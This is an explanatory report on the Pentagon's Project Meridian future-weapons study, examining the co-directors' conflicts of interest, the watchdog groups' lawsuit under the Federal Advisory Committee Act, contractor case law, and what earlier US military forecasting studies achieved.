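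The White House said Musk would excuse himself if he came across a conflict, which left him to decide when he had one. His financial disclosure was confidential, and the White House is not known to have published a list of subjects he had to avoid, so outsiders could not tell whether he had stepped aside from anything.

Senator Warren's office concluded in a report that some of Musk's actions may have violated the ban on acting in matters of personal financial interest, though it said that not every action it listed broke the law. Warren is a political opponent and no court has ruled on the claim, but the White House could have rebutted much of it by releasing a record of Musk's recusals.

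The White House has disclosed some conflict-of-interest information for another special government employee, David Sacks, its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In March 2025 it released a waiver that described what he and his investment firm had sold and why officials considered his remaining interests too small to matter, so people could read that reasoning and dispute it.

When Musk visited the Pentagon in March 2025, The New York Times reported that officials planned to brief him on plans for a possible war with China (Myre, 2025, *Elon Musk's Pentagon visit sparks more questions about his access*). Trump denied it and said such plans should not be shown to a businessman with interests in China. Tesla still builds cars in Shanghai, and a study of gaps in American capabilities could expose Musk to similar information.

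CBPP's *Unprecedented Use of Special Government Employees Raises Serious Ethical Concerns* recommends returning to past practice, in which special government employees supplied specialised expertise and did not make organisational or financial decisions. Advising on future weapons at Meridian is much closer to that practice than cutting agencies' staff at DOGE was. But Musk's advice at Meridian concerns markets in which his company sells, so his conflict of interest is not necessarily smaller than it was at DOGE.

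### Records that would show the safeguards working

The department could answer most of these questions by publishing a few documents:

- *The appointment papers or agreements* for each co-director, which would settle which rules apply.
- *Any waiver*, with the reasons for granting it.
- *A list of subjects each co-director must avoid*, and the name of an official or MITRE lawyer who decides doubtful cases. For Luckey, it might include autonomous aircraft and interceptors.
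- *A log of recusals*, with the date and subject of each one.
- *MITRE's record of changes to the recommendations*, showing who proposed each one and whether the analysts accepted it.
- *A plan for later competitions*, stating what the companies may bid for and how rivals will get the same information.

The first three documents should already exist if the safeguards do, because they are of little use once the members have given their advice. Most of these documents don't need to mention a military weakness, and the department could black out any lines that do. The record of changes is the most sensitive, but an inspector general with the right clearance could read it and publish a summary.

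If a strict list made Luckey avoid autonomous weapons and Musk avoid launch, satellites and AI, the study would lose their advice on the subjects they know best. The department could reduce that loss by letting them answer MITRE's factual questions, such as how fast a factory can build drones, and then having them leave before the analysts discuss what to recommend.

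## Whether the study breaks the law on advisory committees

The department could publish such records at any time. CREW, Public Citizen and POGO have asked a federal court to order it to publish many of them, because the groups believe Meridian is an advisory committee under FACA. If the judge agrees, the department has almost certainly broken the law, since it seems to have skipped nearly every step FACA requires. If the judge finds that MITRE formed the panel and runs it, FACA probably doesn't apply.

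The case depends on who set up the panel and who controls it. The public evidence on who set it up favours the watchdogs, because Hegseth announced the leaders himself. But courts in Washington have often sided with agencies that get outside advice through a contractor. Documents that only the department and MITRE have seen could also help the government.

### The suit and the November motion

The groups filed their suit, No. 26-cv-3856, in the federal district court in Washington on 2 November. They sued the department, along with Hegseth and Michael in their official roles only. They did not sue MITRE or the co-directors, which makes sense because FACA places duties on agencies rather than on their advisers. As a result, a judge would have to reach MITRE's files through the department.

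CREW, Public Citizen and POGO rely on both FACA and the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge unlawful agency decisions. They need the second law because FACA doesn't expressly give private groups a right to sue, and judges have been unwilling to infer one.

Federal News Network reports that, besides the missing charter, notices and records, the groups object to the lack of conflict-of-interest provisions in Hegseth's commissioning memo. They also complain that the department took no steps to protect the advice from inappropriate influence by special interests or by the department itself. The duty to guard against the department's own influence reflects Congress's aim of stopping officials from assembling a panel to tell them what they already think, which could happen even if no member owned defence shares.

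To sue, the groups must show that the department harmed them. CREW and Public Citizen use government records in their research, and they say the department is withholding records that FACA entitles them to see. The Supreme Court accepted that kind of harm as grounds to sue in 1989, in a case Public Citizen helped to bring. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted it again in a suit over an informal group that advised the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to Justia's summary of *VoteVets Action Fund v. United States Department of Veterans Affairs* (2021).

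POGO also says nobody on the panel represents its point of view. That claim is weaker because no group has a right to a particular seat. Judges have also disagreed about what "fairly balanced" means. In another 1989 case, about a food-safety committee, three appeals judges wrote separate opinions on the subject, and one thought courts could not judge balance at all.

On the evening of 16 November the groups asked for a faster decision. Their motion, which CREW and the Project On Government Oversight announced the next day, seeks both a preliminary injunction and summary judgment. To get a preliminary injunction, which is a temporary order, the groups must show that they will probably win, that waiting would cause harm no later ruling could repair, and that the order would be fair to both sides and in the public interest. Summary judgment would end the case without a trial, but a judge can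 grant it only if there is no real dispute about the important facts.

The groups asked for summary judgment two weeks after suing, in effect betting that the memo and the department's announcements already prove their case. The department could counter with a sworn statement from someone at MITRE about how it chose the members and who runs the meetings, and the judge might then want to see documents before ruling.

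As of 5 December, there were no public reports of a response from the department, a hearing or a ruling. The department may well have replied unreported, since the court's local rules normally allow only a week to oppose a preliminary injunction. Its formal answer to the complaint isn't due until January, because the government gets 60 days. For now, its position can only be inferred from its statement to NPR in October that MITRE is responsible for the analysis and the recommendations.

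### What FACA covers and what it requires

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972, partly because it worried that industry panels were shaping policy in private. The law covers any committee, panel, task force or similar group that an agency has "established or utilized" to obtain advice. It exempts groups made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees.

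That exemption from FACA wouldn't cover the panel even if Musk, Luckey and Gingrich turned out to be special government employees. Those jobs are temporary, so the panel would still have members from outside the permanent government.

For a group that FACA covers, the agency must:

- consult the General Services Administration, publish a finding that the committee is in the public interest, and file a charter before the committee meets;
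- choose members with a fair balance of viewpoints and guard against improper influence;
- announce each meeting in the Federal Register, normally at least 15 days ahead, and let the public attend unless an official gives a lawful written reason to close it;
- send a federal official to every meeting and keep detailed minutes;
- make the committee's papers available, apart from those that the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) protects, such as classified documents.

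Meridian could not have given the normally required notice of its first meeting, which took place on the day Hegseth announced the study. An agency can give shorter notice in exceptional circumstances, but it must explain why, and the groups say the department published nothing.

FACA has no general exemption for national security. Congress exempted the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Reserve, and later let the director of national intelligence exempt committees, but it did not exempt the Pentagon.

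The General Services Administration's rules also exclude groups whose members give advice individually rather than as a body. In 1993, when doctors sued over Hillary Clinton's health-care task force, the appeals court in Washington looked for an organised structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose. Meridian seems to have all three, with three co-directors, 21 announced members and a single report due on a fixed date. The department might reply that MITRE's analysts interview the members one by one, but it would have to explain why the members have met as a group at least twice.

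Another exclusion, which matters much more for Meridian, covers a committee that a contractor or other private body creates, as long as the executive branch does not actually manage or control it.

### The contractor cases

This exclusion grew out of court decisions. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court considered a committee that had long rated candidates for federal judgeships for the American Bar Association, the lawyers' professional body. In everyday English, the Justice Department "utilized" the committee, since it asked for the ratings and relied on them.

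Justice William Brennan thought that reading would produce absurd results, such as requiring a charter before a president could ask the leaders of a veterans' post for their opinion on military policy. So the Court read "utilized" narrowly, to cover groups that the government forms itself or that "quasi-public" organisations form on its behalf. The lawyers' committee fit neither category because the association had created it privately, paid for it and ran it.

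A year later the appeals court in Washington applied this to a contractor in *Food Chemical News v. Young*. The Food and Drug Administration had hired a federation of scientific societies to study food safety, and the federation set up a panel of experts. The agency paid for the study and wanted the advice, but the federation chose the experts and ran the panel, so the court decided that FACA didn't apply. In a 1994 case about the US Sentencing Commission, the same court said that an agency "utilizes" a group only if it has something like actual management or control of it.

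*Byrd v. EPA* (1999) is the department's best precedent. The Environmental Protection Agency hired a consulting company to assemble a panel of outside experts to review a paper on whether benzene causes cancer. The agency suggested some names, but the company made the final choice and ran the meeting. The appeals court decided that the agency had neither established nor utilized the panel, even though the panel would not have existed without the agency.

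| Panel | Who wanted it | Who chose the members | Who ran it | Did FACA apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of judges (1989) | The lawyers' association | The association | The association | No |
| Food safety (1990) | The federation, under a government contract | The federation | The federation | No |
| Benzene review (1999) | The agency | The contractor, after the agency suggested names | The contractor | No |
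| Project Meridian | Hegseth | Hegseth announced the leaders; unclear for the rest | MITRE, according to the department | Undecided |

The benzene case shows that an agency can come up with the idea for a panel, pay for it and influence its membership without legally establishing it. The department has a good chance of winning if it can prove that MITRE really chose Meridian's members.

### Who formed Meridian

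The dates make that hard to believe, at least for the co-directors. Hegseth set the study's purpose and presented its three leaders on 30 September, and the panel met that day and the next. MITRE announced its own role only on 2 October. (The memo itself may not name the leaders. CREW credits the names to a Pentagon announcement the same day.)

MITRE could still have been involved earlier. Michael might have arranged the contract in September, and MITRE might have invited people before Hegseth went on stage. It might also have picked the other 18 members on its own. But it would be strange for a contractor to choose a study's leaders and then let a cabinet secretary present them as his own choices. In the benzene case, the agency's head didn't present a chairman to the public before the contractor had said it was involved.

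If the judge decides that Hegseth established the panel, MITRE's independence in running it will hardly matter. FACA covers groups that an agency either established or utilized, and control is the test only for whether a group was utilized. The department's statement to NPR is about who does the analysis and writes the recommendations, so it mostly addresses whether the department utilized the panel, not whether Hegseth established it.

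If the judge decides that MITRE formed the panel, the groups would have to show that department officials manage it, for instance by setting its agenda or approving its conclusions. Federal News Network reports that Hegseth said Michael would oversee the project. Outsiders don't know what that oversight involves. It could mean anything from attending meetings to checking that MITRE delivers on time, and only the second is normal for a contract.

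The department could also argue that the panel advises MITRE, and that only MITRE advises the department. Government lawyers made a similar argument in *EPIC v Drone Advisory Committee motion to dismiss* (2018). They wrote that subgroups of a committee advising the Federal Aviation Administration were not advisory committees, because the agency had not "established or utilized" them. In 2021 the appeals court in Washington agreed that the subgroups did not have to publish their records, since they reported to the main committee and not to the agency.

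This is a cleverer defence than denying Hegseth's role, but it doesn't fit Meridian especially well. The drone subgroups reported to a committee that was subject to FACA, so the public could at least see the advice when it reached that committee, but MITRE doesn't hold open meetings. A judge who accepted the argument would let any agency avoid FACA by paying a contractor to write up what a panel had decided. The department would have a stronger defence if it could show that MITRE's analysts have rejected or rewritten the panel's ideas.

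There is at least one respectable precedent for outsiders advising the Pentagon through MITRE. For years, until 2019, MITRE managed the contract for JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who wrote technical studies for the department and other agencies. JASON did not operate as a FACA committee. But its members chose their own successors, whereas the defence secretary appointed Meridian's leaders in a speech.

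The documents most likely to settle the matter are MITRE's contract or task order for the study, with its date, and the invitations to the members. If the invitations came from Hegseth's office in September, the department's defence is very weak. If MITRE drew up its own list and then sent them, the case is closer to that of the benzene panel.

### What the exemption for the National Academies implies

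If the judge decides that MITRE formed the panel, the groups can still argue that FACA applies. In the 1989 case, the Supreme Court gave the National Academy of Sciences as an example of a quasi-public organisation whose committees FACA could cover. The appeals court in Washington followed that suggestion in January 1997, in a suit that animal-welfare campaigners had brought over an Academy committee revising a guide to the care of laboratory animals. It decided that FACA applied even though the Academy had formed the committee and the government did not control it.

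The Academy feared that the ruling would let officials interfere with its studies. That December, Congress exempted committees created by the National Academy of Sciences and the National Academy of Public Administration from FACA's ordinary rules, but set other conditions. An agency can use a committee's advice only if the academy that created it publishes the proposed members' names, takes comments on them, discloses their conflicts of interest, opens the meetings where the committee gathers evidence and publishes the final report.

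Congress gave FFRDCs no such exemption, though it had relied on them for decades. The watchdogs can therefore argue that Congress exempts quasi-public advisers by name when it wants to. MITRE looks fairly quasi-public too. It was founded in 1958 to work on air defence for the Air Force, gets most of its income from federal agencies, and has access to sensitive data that ordinary contractors don't.

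There are good replies to this argument. Congress chartered the Academy in 1863 specifically to advise the government, and MITRE has no such charter. Congress also made the 1997 change to undo a court decision it disliked, so its silence about FFRDCs may only mean that nobody had sued over one. Two years later, in the benzene case, the appeals court again took a narrow view of which panels FACA covers. But the contractor in that case was an ordinary company, so the court did not have to decide whether FACA covers a panel formed by an FFRDC. No appeals court seems to have decided that since.

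It would be odd if MITRE's panel had no duties under FACA while the Academy must disclose its members' conflicts, but that wouldn't necessarily make the arrangement illegal. This argument is best seen as a backup to the simpler one that Hegseth formed the panel himself.

### How other recent suits ended

Plaintiffs have won several recent FACA cases, though usually in cases where no contractor was involved.

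In September 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, sued the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt chaired and which had been meeting in private. Congress had created the commission by statute, so the government could not deny having established it. The government argued instead that a body already subject to FOIA as an agency could not also be an advisory committee. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected this argument in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2020), and the commission had to open its meetings and publish its papers.

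McFadden contrasted FOIA, under which an agency hands over existing documents when someone asks for them, with FACA, which requires publication without a request. Anyone can send the department a FOIA request about Meridian, but the study lasts only 120 days, so the answer could easily arrive after the report.

The 2025 suits over DOGE went worse for the plaintiffs, who included two of the groups suing over Meridian. CREW was a plaintiff in the American Public Health Association's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2025), which described DOGE as an advisory committee. Public Citizen brought its own case and dropped it on 3 March. Later that month the judge refused to order early disclosure of evidence in a related suit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Trump*. In April government lawyers asked the judge to dismiss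 the remaining cases, arguing that FACA gives private groups no right to sue and that the plaintiffs had not shown that DOGE had a fixed membership or gave advice as a group.

Those arguments would be less useful to the government now. Trump had made DOGE part of the White House on his first day in office, and its staff went into agencies and cut contracts rather than giving advice. Meridian's members were announced by name and only advise. The argument about the right to sue is still a problem for part of the complaint, but the department is plainly an agency, so the groups can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act instead.

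Another DOGE case shows how slow such lawsuits can be. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, sued the Interior Department in March 2025. A year later, the Center for Biological Diversity (2026) was still revising its complaint, which by then also named the Federal Aviation Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Center for Biological Diversity v. U.S. Department of Interior* lists the case as ongoing.

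The closest recent case on timing involved climate science. In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five researchers who doubted mainstream views on the dangers of climate change. They worked in private and wrote a report that the Environmental Protection Agency cited when it proposed to repeal its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. The Environmental Defense Fund and another group sued on 12 August. Two days later, in their *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction and a Stay* (2025), they asked for an emergency order or, failing that, summary judgment. The watchdogs are asking for much the same combination against Meridian.

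The plaintiffs never stopped the group's work, but they made its report much less useful. The Energy Department dissolved the group in early September. On 17 September Judge William Young, in Boston, refused the preliminary injunction but rejected the government's claim that the five had merely exchanged information. On 30 January 2026 he ruled that the department had violated FACA. When the Environmental Protection Agency completed the repeal in February, it did not rely on the report.

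Wright had chosen the five himself, without going through a contractor. The case is therefore good evidence that a cabinet secretary can't hand-pick a private panel, but it doesn't support the watchdogs' argument about MITRE.

### What a court could still do before 28 January

Judge Young took 34 days to decide the emergency request. If the judge in the Meridian case takes as long, a decision would come on about 20 December, with more than five weeks of the study left. Young's final ruling came 171 days after the suit began. At that pace, a final ruling on Meridian would come in late April, almost three months after Hegseth gets the report.

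An order to preserve records is the easiest to obtain. It would place almost no burden on the department, since federal law already requires agencies to keep their records, and destroyed minutes are the clearest example of harm that no later ruling can repair. The order should cover MITRE's files and the members' private messages as well as the department's documents.

An order to open the records would still be useful after January, because Congress won't vote on funding for most of the recommendations until months later. The department could withhold classified material, but it would have to release the charter, the agendas and any unclassified papers the panel had received. Members could then see who had argued for a weapon before voting on whether to fund it.

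A court order halting the study is much harder to get. In a 2008 case about Navy sonar and whales, the Supreme Court told judges to give a lot of weight to military leaders' views about harm to national defence. The department will presumably say a delay would help China. The watchdogs can reply that Meridian is a study and that Hegseth chose the deadline, so a delay of a few weeks would not make any soldier less safe. That seems right, though a cautious judge might prefer to order the records opened and let the panel continue.

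A judge in Washington stopped a similar body in 2020. Attorney General William Barr had set up a commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement, and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund sued. On 1 October, weeks before the commission's report was due, Judge John Bates ruled that it had violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), partly because its membership lacked balance, and ordered it to stop work until it complied. He later let the Justice Department publish the report if it carried a disclaimer about the violation.

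If a judge halted Meridian on 20 December, the department could not easily restart it in time. Even if a charter were ready that day, the usual 15 days' notice would push the next meeting to 4 January, just over three weeks before the deadline. New members would also need security clearances. Hegseth would probably have to extend the study or change how it works.

Hegseth could easily restructure the study by having MITRE's analysts finish the report by themselves and question Musk, Luckey and the others separately, as individual experts. FACA generally allows that. The watchdogs would not get open meetings, but the founders would no longer direct the study, which would answer part of the complaint about self-interest. The same workaround would limit the effect of an order cancelling Hegseth's memo, since he could write a new one that asks MITRE for a study and doesn't mention a panel.

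The groups also want the judge to bar the department from relying on the recommendations. Courts have occasionally done this. In 1994 an appeals court in Atlanta blocked the government from using a report on the Alabama sturgeon, a rare fish, because the scientists who wrote it had worked in violation of FACA. But in a 1998 case about a review of fusion research for nuclear weapons, the appeals court in Washington, whose decisions bind the judge here, treated such a ban as a last resort.

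A ban on using the study would also be difficult to enforce. A wildlife agency has to publish its reasons for listing a fish, so a judge can check whether it used a forbidden report, but the Pentagon doesn't have to explain in public why it wants 1,000 drones. Hegseth and Michael would still remember what they have heard, and an official could easily propose the same drones in next year's budget and cite an Air Force study instead. A disclaimer like the one on Barr's report might do more good, because it would make the study harder to quote in Congress.

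## What earlier studies of future war achieved

Even if the study survives the lawsuit, its value depends on whether outsiders working fast can see how war will change and get the armed forces to buy different weapons. The US government has tried this many times since the Second World War. Some studies led to important weapons, but usually because someone in government spent years pushing for those weapons afterwards.

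### Six earlier studies

The table compares six well-known examples. The times run from the start of work to the main report.

| Study | Who led it | Time taken | Access | What it saw or missed | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Toward New Horizons* (1945) | Theodore von Kármán, an aerodynamics professor | 13 months | Captured German laboratories and scientists | Saw supersonic aircraft and guided missiles; gave little space to satellites | A permanent Air Force science board and a test centre |
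| Killian panel (1954–55) | James Killian, president of MIT | 7 months | Military and CIA secrets, and the president himself | Saw that missiles would make a surprise attack easier | The U-2 spy plane; support for missiles on submarines |
| Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program (1973–75) | Several panel chairs, including the strategist Albert Wohlstetter | About 18 months | Pentagon research agencies | Saw the value of precision weapons; planned for a Soviet invasion that never came | A radar aircraft and a long-range missile |
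| Hart-Rudman Commission (1998–2001) | Former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman | About 2.5 years | Officials across the government | Saw that an attack could kill many people on American soil | A homeland security department, after the attack |
| Long-range plan (2014–15) | Stephen Welby, a Pentagon official | About 9 months | The department, plus more than 300 outside submissions | Hard to judge, since it aimed at about 2030 | No weapon clearly traceable to it |
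| National Security Commission on AI (2018–21) | Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | 2 years from its first meeting | Classified briefings | Saw that AI and computer chips would be central to rivalry with China | Several laws and larger AI budgets |

The studies predicted the general direction of technology better than they predicted which war the weapons would be used in. How much anyone acted on their advice also varied a lot.

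Gingrich helped start the Hart-Rudman Commission and served on it. In September 1999 the commission warned that "Americans will likely die on American soil, possibly in large numbers", and in early 2001 it recommended a single agency for homeland security. The government did little in response until the September 11 attacks. Officials then had the commission's plan to draw on, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. The commission also wanted the government to double its research spending by 2010, which did not happen.

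The AI commission was more successful with Congress, partly because its staff drafted legislation that members could use. Work and Schmidt (2019), in *In Search of Ideas*, described four working groups, on research, military uses, the workforce and international cooperation, and said they wanted their reports to "inform better legislation". In 2022 Congress approved about $52 billion for American chipmaking, which the commission had supported. The chip industry had supported it too, so it is hard to know how much difference the commission made. Its proposal for a national academy to train government technologists has made no progress.

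The 2014 plan had the task most like Meridian's, but a Pentagon engineer ran it and anyone could send in ideas. ScienceBlog's *U.S. Defense Dep't* reports that the plan had four named areas (undersea warfare, space, control of the air and strikes from it, and defence against aircraft and missiles) and a fifth for any other promising technology. Five teams were to visit the people with the most interesting proposals, and the best ideas were to go to the defense secretary in mid-2015.

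Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary behind the plan, soon argued that AI and autonomy should be central to American strategy. In 2017 he set up Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse drone video. That may be the nearest thing to a result, though a separate Defense Science Board study had also led him toward AI and autonomy.

### From a 1973 study to the Gulf War

The 1973 programme is probably the strongest argument for Meridian, because its advice can be traced through to its use in battle. The Vietnam War was ending, defence budgets were falling, and the Soviet Union and its allies had far more tanks in Europe than NATO did. The Pentagon's advanced research agency, now called DARPA, wanted to give the president a way to stop an invasion without starting a nuclear war.

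According to ScienceBlog, the group recommended conventional weapons with "near-zero miss capability". A missile that can hit within a few metres of a tank column doesn't need a nuclear warhead to destroy it.

In 1977 the department's leaders told DARPA to combine the most promising technologies into one system for attacking deep behind the front. The resulting programme, Assault Breaker, had three main parts:

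1. An aircraft would find moving tanks with radar from well behind friendly lines.
2. A ground-launched missile would fly to the area.
3. The missile would release small munitions that homed in on individual tanks.

DARPA demonstrated the parts of Assault Breaker together in New Mexico in 1982. The armed forces never fielded it as a single system, but they developed each part. The radar aircraft became JSTARS, the missile became the Army Tactical Missile System (ATACMS), and the tank-hunting munition became the BLU-108. American forces used two JSTARS test aircraft and the first ATACMS missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. The BLU-108 was not ready by then, and American aircraft first dropped it in combat in 2003, 30 years after the study began.

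Work told much of this story in early 2015 while promoting his own plan as the successor to the earlier effort, so he had a reason to make that effort look decisive. The Air Force had already used laser-guided bombs in Vietnam, where they brought down the heavily defended Thanh Hoa bridge in 1972. The study group's contribution was to see that the same technology could change a war against tanks.

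It also needed someone to push the idea. William Perry, who became the Pentagon's research chief in 1977, made precision weapons a priority and protected their funding. Perry too had founded a technology company, the defence electronics firm ESL, and he sold his shares when he took the government job. He later held the title that Michael holds now, under secretary for research and engineering. His career suggests that the Pentagon can use a founder's judgement without letting him keep his stake, though few founders with holdings as large as Musk's would agree to sell.

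### The nuclear-powered bomber

Project Lexington, a less famous study, had a capable panel but led to nothing. In the summer of 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission asked this group of scientists and engineers at MIT whether a nuclear reactor could power an aircraft. The Air Force liked the idea because a nuclear-powered bomber could stay in the air for days and reach any target without refuelling.

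The group concluded within a few months that nuclear flight was probably achievable but would take about 15 years and cost at least $1 billion. The government expanded its programme. General Electric ran jet engines on reactor heat in ground tests in Idaho, and between 1955 and 1957 a converted bomber made 47 flights carrying a small reactor, which never powered the aircraft.

President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961. He said that the government had spent nearly 15 years and about $1 billion on it, and that a militarily useful aircraft was still a remote prospect.

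The panel had estimated the cost and time fairly well. But the shielding that protected the crew was extremely heavy, and a crash could have scattered radioactive material over a wide area. Meanwhile, ordinary bombers began refueling in flight, and long-range missiles could reach the same targets in half an hour. The experts had focused on whether engineers could build the aircraft and gave less attention to the more important question of whether it would still be needed.

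Meridian could easily make the same mistake, since its founders know much more about building drones than about how an enemy might stop them.

People remember *Toward New Horizons* and the Killian panel largely because they succeeded. The Defense Science Board alone has published hundreds of reports since 1956, and most have few readers today. When Work needed a precedent for his plan, he naturally chose the study that led to JSTARS over Project Lexington, which led to a grounded bomber. The six studies in the table are a biased sample for the same reason, so they show that a panel can change what the military buys, but not how often this happens. To estimate that, a researcher would have to follow every recommendation from every study in a given period, including the forgotten ones.

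### Why armed forces adopt some forecasts

In 2023 the Joint Staff's J7 directorate, which works on the future design of the force, asked a team of Army War College students why some visions of war succeed. The team spent eight months on the question, twice as long as Meridian has for a much larger one. In *Back to the Futures* (Simmons, Raisch and colleagues, 2024), the team rated its own confidence as moderate.

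The team mainly studied the years between the two world wars. They judged it "highly likely", which they define as a 71–85% chance, that the critical factor in designing a force is strategic vision, meaning a clear idea of whom a country will fight, where, when and how. The US Navy had little money in the 1930s, but it correctly expected to fight Japan and spent what it had on aircraft carriers. France prepared for a defensive war and adapted poorly.

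In their account, research money also has to arrive early and steadily, since a country that waits for a war cannot catch up quickly. New ideas also need "innovation champions", people who connect an invention to a military need and protect it from the bureaucracy. Perry fits that description. The Soviet Union had a promising plan for fast armoured attacks, but Stalin purged the officers behind it, which badly delayed its use.

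The study's obvious weakness is that Simmons and colleagues already knew who had done well in 1940 when they decided whose vision had been clear. Their leading example, Germany, had excellent tank tactics but lost the war. A military can foresee the next battle well and still misjudge the war, and Meridian's founders have said much more about battles than about wars as a whole.

Political scientists disagree about whether outsiders can force this kind of change. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen argued that armed forces rarely reform themselves in peacetime, so civilian leaders who fear defeat have to step in, often with help from unconventional officers. British civilians did so in the 1930s when they pushed the Royal Air Force to invest in fighters and radar, which helped win the Battle of Britain. Hegseth could reasonably claim to be doing the same.

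Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), thought civilians and mavericks mattered much less. In his account, respected senior officers bring about change by creating careers for younger officers who believe in the new way of fighting. The US Navy adopted carriers partly because Admiral William Moffett made sure pilots could rise to command them. Such change usually takes about a generation, because the younger officers have to reach senior rank.

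If Rosen is right, the Autonomous Warfare Command could matter more than Meridian, because it would give officers who specialise in drones a career path, provided the services promote people who serve there. A report that identifies the right drone but leaves fighter pilots in control of every promotion board would probably change little. If Posen is right, pressure from Hegseth could be enough, but he would have to keep applying it after January.

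### Whether 120 days is too short

Meridian has less time than any of the six studies had. The Killian panel, the fastest of them, took about seven months, and the AI commission took two years.

However, the best argument for Hegseth's deadline is the work of one small team on the Killian panel. On 26 July 1954, President Eisenhower asked Killian to lead the study. The team, under Edwin Land, the founder of the camera company Polaroid, looked for better ways to gather intelligence on the Soviet Union. By early November Land was urging the CIA to build a high-altitude spy plane, and Eisenhower approved it on 24 November, 121 days after his request to Killian. The plane, the U-2, flew the following August and was photographing the Soviet Union by July 1956.

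A few experts can find an important weapon or aircraft in four months, but Land's team had large advantages. Lockheed had already designed the aircraft, and the Air Force had turned it down. The team had one fairly narrow problem, and the president was impatient for an answer. The CIA could pay for the plane secretly, outside the usual purchasing process.

Meridian's subject is much wider. If its members studied Hegseth's five fields one at a time, 120 days would allow 24 for each and leave no time for space or the rest of the century. They can work in parallel, but Meridian has 21 announced members, while Killian had about 40 experts for three main topics.

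Supporters of a short deadline can also point to how easily dates slip. The Pentagon had already extended the 2014 plan's deadline for outside ideas twice when Welby spoke to reporters about it. MITRE's *Innovation at Warfighting Speed* (2026) reports that speakers at its April summit preferred an "80%" solution now to a perfect one that comes too late.

That is good advice for buying a drone the Army can improve next year, but worse for a forecast the panel won't be around to correct. The department could keep most of the benefit of speed by publishing the list of urgent projects on time and asking another group to revisit the longer forecast every year or two.

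The early studies also took ideas from more people. Work and Schmidt promised that the AI commission's staff would read every article that outsiders published in response to their questions, and that at least two of the writers would speak to the commissioners. Meridian has no known equivalent. An open call takes time to organise, but it is one of the few ways a small panel can hear from people it would not have thought to invite.

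### How earlier leaders handled their business interests

Earlier studies also had conflicts of interest. Von Kármán co-founded Aerojet, a maker of rocket engines, in 1942, two years before the Army Air Forces asked him which technologies to pursue. His team's trip to Germany in 1945 included George Schairer, a senior Boeing engineer. Schairer saw wind-tunnel results showing that swept-back wings worked at high speed and told Boeing to change the bomber it was designing. That bomber became the B-47, a success for Boeing, which built about 2,000 of them with its partners.

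Critics expect Meridian's members to gain this kind of early knowledge. The Air Force also got a much better bomber, so the public benefited as well as the company. Early knowledge is harder to defend if a company uses it only to beat its rivals to a contract.

Other studies had similar overlaps:

- *Killian panel*: MIT ran Lincoln Laboratory, an air-defence centre from which MITRE later split off, while its president led a study that covered air defence. James Baker, an astronomer on Land's team, went on to design lenses for the U-2's cameras.
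- *1973 programme*: Donald Hicks of the aircraft maker Northrop led the panel on advanced technology.
- *Hart-Rudman*: Norman Augustine, a commissioner, had recently run Lockheed Martin and still sat on its board.
- *AI commission*: its members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which sell cloud computing to the government.

Safra Catz of Oracle, a member of Meridian's panel, was also on the AI commission. Schmidt's role there later drew criticism. CNBC reported in 2022 that he and organisations connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman, and that the public was not told about them at the time.

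Only the 2014 plan largely avoided conflicts of interest, because officials judged the proposals that companies sent in. It also achieved the least, but one case is far too little evidence to conclude that conflicts of interest produce better studies. *Toward New Horizons* and the Killian panel came before the modern conflict law of 1962 and the advisory-committee law of 1972, so their success is little evidence of whether today's rules hinder such studies. The AI commission had to open its meetings after losing in court and still finished a long report.

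None of these leaders had a stake like Musk's in a current military supplier. Von Kármán is the most similar to Luckey, since both founded companies that sold to the armed forces. But von Kármán's company, Aerojet, was small during the war, while Luckey's Anduril is already a major Army supplier.

### The Office of Net Assessment

The Pentagon already had an office that studied future war when Hegseth became secretary. The Office of Net Assessment, created in 1973, compared American military strength with that of other countries over decades. Andrew Marshall ran it for its first 41 years. In the early 1990s his staff argued that sensors and precision weapons were changing war, and that rivals would eventually have them too.

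The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) credits the office with anticipating China's military challenge by several decades. The office had only about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million a year. At that rate, $1 billion would fund its research for 50 years. The government spent the same amount on the nuclear bomber, before adjusting for inflation.

Hegseth closed the office on 13 March 2025. A memo obtained by Breaking Defense (2025) reassigned its civilian staff, sent its military staff back to their services and cancelled related contracts. A spokesman suggested that the department would restructure and reopen the office, according to a New York Times report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025). Hegseth restored it that October with a smaller budget and less influence, though a June 2026 list of officials from the Department of Defense (2026) still classes it as disestablished.

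Republicans had some reasons to dislike the office. Fox News (2025) reported complaints that it paid for projects unrelated to its mission. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, greeted the closure with "Praise the Lord." He had objected for years to the office's contracts with Stefan Halper, an academic who was also an FBI informant. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the office had kept poor records of Halper's work.

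Those are reasons to supervise an office more closely, and they apply to Meridian too if it keeps poor records. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that closing the office would turn the Pentagon towards short-term priorities. A 120-day study fits that prediction fairly well, even if its subject is the distant future.

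Hegseth wants Meridian to produce a list of things to build, whereas Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, preferred to diagnose problems and leave the remedies to others. The office's long comparisons of American and rival forces would still be a useful starting point for Meridian's list, because they consider how an opponent might respond.

### The Science, Technology and Innovation Board

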